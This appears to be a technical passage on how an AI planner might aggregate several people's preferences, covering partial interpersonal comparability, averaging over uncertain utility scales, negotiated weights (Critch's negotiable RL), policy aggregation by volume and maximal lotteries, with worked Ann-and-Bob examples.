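As Mononen showed, choices that depart from expected utility can reveal how a society weighs people and compares their utilities. The result covers rules that value an option x at

min over λ in Λ of Σᵢ λᵢuᵢ(x),

where each λ is a list of weights that add up to 1, and Λ is a set of such lists. Society always uses the list that gives the lowest total. If Λ contains a single list, the rule is an ordinary weighted sum. If it contains every possible list, the rule is maximin.

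If the available lotteries are varied enough, the choices determine both Λ and everyone's utilities, up to one multiplier and one constant shared by all. This requires that any shift of utility from one person to another change total welfare in at least some situation. A plain weighted sum doesn't meet this condition, because some shifts between two people never change the total.

Lotteries that Mononen calls *neutral* show where the common scale comes from. A lottery is neutral if mixing it into two alternatives, with the same probability in each, never changes how society ranks them. Under the condition above, neutral lotteries give everyone the same utility. Suppose an observer has estimated Ann's utilities for A, B and C as 1, 0.6 and 0 and Bob's as 0, 1.5 and 3, without knowing how the scales relate. Society's choices reveal two neutral lotteries:

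- A fair coin toss between A and C is worth 0.5 to Ann and 1.5 to Bob.
- A lottery with ten chances in eleven of B and one in eleven of C is worth about 0.545 to Ann and 1.636 to Bob.

Ann gains about 0.045 from moving to the second lottery, and Bob gains about 0.136 on the estimated scale. Society treats them as equally well off in both lotteries, so the two gains must be equal, and Bob's estimated utilities are three times too large.

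The method assumes that every individual maximises expected utility, and that society never ranks a mixture of two lotteries below the worse of the two. It is not known whether the method extends to other kinds of social rule. To use it, an observer would need to see society rank many lotteries, including ones that no institution normally considers.

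## Deciding with partial comparisons or none

Every way of measuring relative scales depends on an assumption that someone can reject, and two judges may disagree as sharply as Erin and Frank did about Ann's and Bob's units. A planner who can't settle the dispute can still use whatever the judges agree on, or choose a rule that doesn't need a common scale.

### A range of relative scales

Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that economists had considered only two extremes, full comparability and none, although many ordinary judgments lie in between. One of Sen's examples, recounted by Pivato (2010) in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, is the burning of Rome. We can judge that Nero's gain was smaller than the other Romans' combined losses without knowing exactly how to convert one person's welfare into another's.

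Under *partial comparability*, the planner names a set of weights that might be right, and ranks x above y only if the weighted sum favours x for every weight in the set. For Ann and Bob, the set is a range for k, the number that multiplies Bob's utilities while Ann's stay fixed. Replacing y with x changes the sum by

[u_Ann(x) − u_Ann(y)] + k·[u_Bob(x) − u_Bob(y)].

This is a straight line in k, so the planner only has to check the two ends of the range.

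As before, the sums for A, B and C are 1, 0.6 + 0.5k and k. B beats A when k is above 0.8, C beats A when k is above 1, and C beats B when k is above 1.2.

| Range for k | Rankings that hold throughout | Options still in the running |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.1 | B above A, B above C | B |
| 0.9 to 1.5 | B above A | B, C |
| 0.5 to 2 | None | A, B, C |

Even a wide range of values for k can rule out an option. Vacuuming the carpet, worth 0.25 to Ann and 0.6 to Bob, has a higher sum than mopping (B) only if k is above 3.5. Erin puts k at 3 and Frank puts it at 1/3, so they disagree about A, B and C, but both must rank mopping above vacuuming. A rule that required Ann and Bob to agree could not give this ranking, because Bob prefers vacuuming. If the range includes every positive k, the only rankings left are those on which Ann and Bob agree.

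The planner should also compare lotteries. When k ranges from 1/3 to 4, no single plan beats vacuuming at every k, but a coin toss between mopping and cleaning the kitchen does, because Ann and Bob both prefer it to vacuuming.

Pivato argues that crude comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as taxing the very rich to help the very poor, or quarantining a few people to stop a deadly plague. Pivato also suggests a source for such comparisons. Someone who knows that they became happier after leaving a job has compared two somewhat different minds, their own before and after. If people can accurately compare minds similar to their own, we may be able to chain these local comparisons together to reach very different people, though many pairs would remain unranked.

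Choices alone are consistent with every positive k, so any narrower range is a calibration assumption, though a weaker one than a single exchange rate. With only a range, the planner no longer has a complete ranking. Sen and others have argued that a complete ranking may be neither possible nor necessary, but the robot still has to act. If it stops whenever it can't rank the options, it picks A, just as it would if k were known to be below 0.8.

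### Averaging over an uncertain scale

A planner could instead give each value of k a probability and maximise the expected sum. As with the average of Erin's and Frank's answers, the result depends on whose unit the planner holds fixed. If k is equally likely to be 1/4 or 4, Bob's multiplier, k, has a mean of 2.125 in Ann's unit, and Ann's multiplier, 1/k, has the same mean in Bob's unit, so fixing one person's unit gives the other person's reward more weight.

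| Unit held fixed | Ann's weight | Bob's weight | Sum for A | Sum for B | Sum for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's | 1 | 2.125 | 1 | 1.66 | 2.125 | C |
| Bob's | 2.125 | 1 | 2.125 | 1.78 | 1 | A |

In Ann's unit, her stakes are the same whether k is 1/4 or 4, and Bob's are either large or small. The case with large stakes for Bob contributes bigger numbers, so it dominates the average. In Bob's unit, the case with large stakes for Ann dominates. To average the two cases, we need to know how a unit in one compares with a unit in the other, and a probability distribution for k doesn't provide that information. Holding Ann's unit fixed makes sense if the planner knows how much Ann's gains matter and is unsure only about Bob's.

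Methods that treat Ann and Bob symmetrically can still disagree with each other. One method takes the geometric mean of k. Another rescales the two weights to add up to 1 for each possible k, then averages them. Both give equal weights in the example above. But if k is equally likely to be 1/4 or 6, the geometric mean is 1.22, so C wins. Under the second method, Bob's weight is 0.2 or 0.86, which averages 0.53 against Ann's 0.47. The ratio is 1.12, so B wins.

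Uncertainty can also be a reason to wait and learn more. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) studies conflicting evidence about one person's reward. In one example, Alice asks an assistant for the shortest flight, although she has usually preferred cheaper ones. The assistant should keep several possible trade-offs between time and money in mind, and check with her before booking. A planner who is unsure about k could likewise delay irreversible steps. Waiting helps only if it brings evidence about the relative scale, and further choices by Ann or Bob do not provide any.

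### Weights that people agree on

People can also set the weights themselves, either by negotiating or by recognising a right to a certain share, such as an equal say for each member of a family. Either way, they also have to agree on units, because equal weights have no definite meaning without them.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) treats the choice of weights as a bargaining problem. Each side compares a proposed deal with its best alternative to an agreement, such as buying its own robot. If these alternatives are worth 0.7 to Ann and 0.3 to Bob, none of A, B and C is acceptable to both. But a lottery with a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of B is worth 0.72 to Ann and 0.35 to Bob, so both would accept it.

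This lottery maximises the weighted sum only when k is exactly 0.8. At that value, A, B and every lottery between them tie, so agreeing on the weights does not determine what the robot should do. Critch suggests adjusting the utility functions very slightly, so that each pair of weights has a single best outcome.

Bargaining doesn't require a common unit, because Ann and Bob each judge the deal on their own scale. For the same reason, it doesn't reflect how much each has at stake. If all of Bob's utilities tripled, including that of his alternative, he would accept the same deals. A person with a poor alternative has to accept worse deals, however much they stand to lose. Critch also warns that people may exaggerate how good their alternatives are, or how much the machine's decisions affect them. Shilov and colleagues measure welfare by multiplying everyone's gains over a baseline. This product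 doesn't reflect the size of Bob's stakes either, because tripling his utilities triples it for every option and leaves the ranking unchanged.

#### When people hold different beliefs

Agreed weights have to change over time if people disagree about the facts. *Servant of Many Masters* gives the example of a robot that must divide a cake between two people, here called Ann and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Ann is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

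Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. Suppose the robot instead gives all of it to Ann if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan. A robot that looks at the cake and then applies fixed weights can't give both of them an expected 27.

To see how the weights must change, recall that a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of expected utilities. Each person's expected utility uses that person's own beliefs, so an outcome that follows a red cake counts with probability 0.9 for Ann and 0.1 for Bob. When the robot sees a red cake, it should therefore maximise

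w_Ann × 0.9 × u_Ann + w_Bob × 0.1 × u_Bob.

With equal initial weights, this comes to 27 if Ann gets the whole cake, 20 if they split it and 3 if Bob gets it all. In general, the robot multiplies each person's initial weight by the probability that person assigned to everything the robot has observed so far. The person who predicts better therefore gains influence over the robot's decisions, as if the two had made a bet.

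Whatever colour the cake turns out to be, the plan gives one person 30 and the other nothing, whereas splitting the cake would have given them a total of 40. If their units are comparable, the plan that both prefer in advance is certain to produce a lower total than splitting.

Desai, Critch and Russell, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, simulated such an agent on a grid that might be slippery. One principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that 20% of moves would fail. In a world without slips, the agent first headed towards goal 2. Each successful move multiplied the second principal's relative weight by 0.8, and after eight successful moves the agent turned towards goal 1. In a slippery world, the first move failed. The first principal's weight then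 fell permanently to zero, because that principal had believed a failure was impossible.

Desai and colleagues point out that a losing party may be tempted to end the cooperation. In the world without slips, the second principal still expected a good result until the agent turned, and then expected a much worse one.

The theorem determines how the ratio of the weights changes, but not its starting value. If the principals have the same beliefs, the ratio never changes, and the result is Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

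### Voting over policies

People can still vote on policies when their gains can't be compared. Each person could rank all the policies, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) measure the volume of a set of policies instead of counting the policies in it.

They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less if rewards are discounted. The possible lists of frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and a person's expected return is a weighted sum of the frequencies. The policies that Ann likes less than a given policy therefore lie on one side of a flat cut through the solid. Their share of the total volume is the chance that she prefers the given policy to one drawn at random. Rescaling or shifting her reward doesn't move the cut, so the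 share stays the same.

Alamdari and colleagues adapt several voting and fairness rules to these shares. Their version of the Borda rule picks the policy with the highest total share. The *max-quantile* rule picks the policy whose lowest share is highest. They prove that some policy always gets a share of at least 1/e, about 37%, from every person, regardless of how many people there are or how much they disagree. The proof uses the solid's centre of gravity, because any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side.

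In a one-off choice between A, B and C, the policies are lotteries over the three options, and they form a triangle. Ann prefers B to 60% of these lotteries and Bob prefers it to 50%. These shares add up to 1.1, the highest total for any lottery. The table shows what happens if we add option D, worth −4 to Ann and 0.2 to Bob, or a second button on the robot that also carries out C.

| Available options | Highest total share | Highest lowest share |
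|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B for certain | 95% B, 5% C |
| A, B, C, D | 55% B, 45% C | 68% B, 32% C |
| A, B, C and a second button for C | 95% B, 5% C | 69% B, 31% C |

With D available, Ann prefers even C to 70% of the lotteries, so she loses less on this measure when the choice moves from B towards C. The second button adds no new outcome, but it makes C likely in a larger share of the lotteries. The share of lotteries to which Ann prefers B rises from 60% to 84%, while Bob's falls from 50% to 25%, so the max-quantile rule moves towards C. These rules don't need a common unit of utility, but they depend on how the engineer lists the available actions.

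Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules in a simulation with five warehouses and an inspector who could visit at most one per step. A neglected warehouse could become risky and then have an incident. In one setting, each of five simulated people cared about a different warehouse. The researchers multiplied each person's penalties for incidents by a random factor, then used the Gini index, which is 0 for perfect equality, to measure how unequal the results were. The index was 0.44 for the policy with the highest sum of returns and about 0.02 for both the Borda and max-quantile rules.

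For these scores, the researchers rescaled each person's returns to run from 0 to 1, which treats the random factors as arbitrary. Those factors could differ by as much as 20 to 1. If an incident really were 20 times as bad for one person as for another, a planner who wanted to maximise average utility would be right to protect that person's warehouse first, but the voting rules would not reflect the difference.

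### Maximal lotteries

In a simpler kind of vote, each person says only which of two options they prefer. As the example of three people with cyclic preferences showed, one majority may prefer B to A, another C to B and a third A to C. A *maximal lottery* resolves such cycles by picking an option at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other lottery beats it. One lottery beats another if, when we draw an option from each, more people on average prefer the first lottery's option than the second's. A maximal lottery always exists.

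If 100 people prefer B to A by a margin of 10 votes, C to B by 20 and A to C by 30, the maximal lottery picks A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/2 and C with probability 1/6. Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Against A, for example, the lottery wins by 10 votes with probability 1/2 and loses by 30 with probability 1/6, so its expected margin is zero.

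Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to noisy choices. In that setting, if each user makes one comparison, no method can have a better worst-case guarantee.

Maximal lotteries avoid some of the problems of rules based on volume. A second button for C would only divide C's probability between the two buttons. Removing an option that the lottery never picks changes nothing, because the remaining options still can't beat the lottery. But the rule uses even less information about stakes, since it ignores the relative sizes of each person's own gains. If Ann and Bob are the only voters, their preferences cancel out on every pair among A, B and C, so every lottery over the three is maximal.

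Suppose instead that 51 people have Ann's preferences and 49 have Bob's. A beats both B and C by two votes, so the maximal lottery picks A with certainty. The Borda rule based on volume would pick B, which everyone ranks at least second. Halpern and colleagues mention the usual complaint that Borda favours bland answers over distinctive ones that divide opinion, but here that choice spares the 49 their worst option. On the original scales, B also has the highest sum, 55.1 against 51 for A and 49 for C. The maximal lottery would still pick A even if each of the 49 had a thousand times as much at stake as each of the 51.
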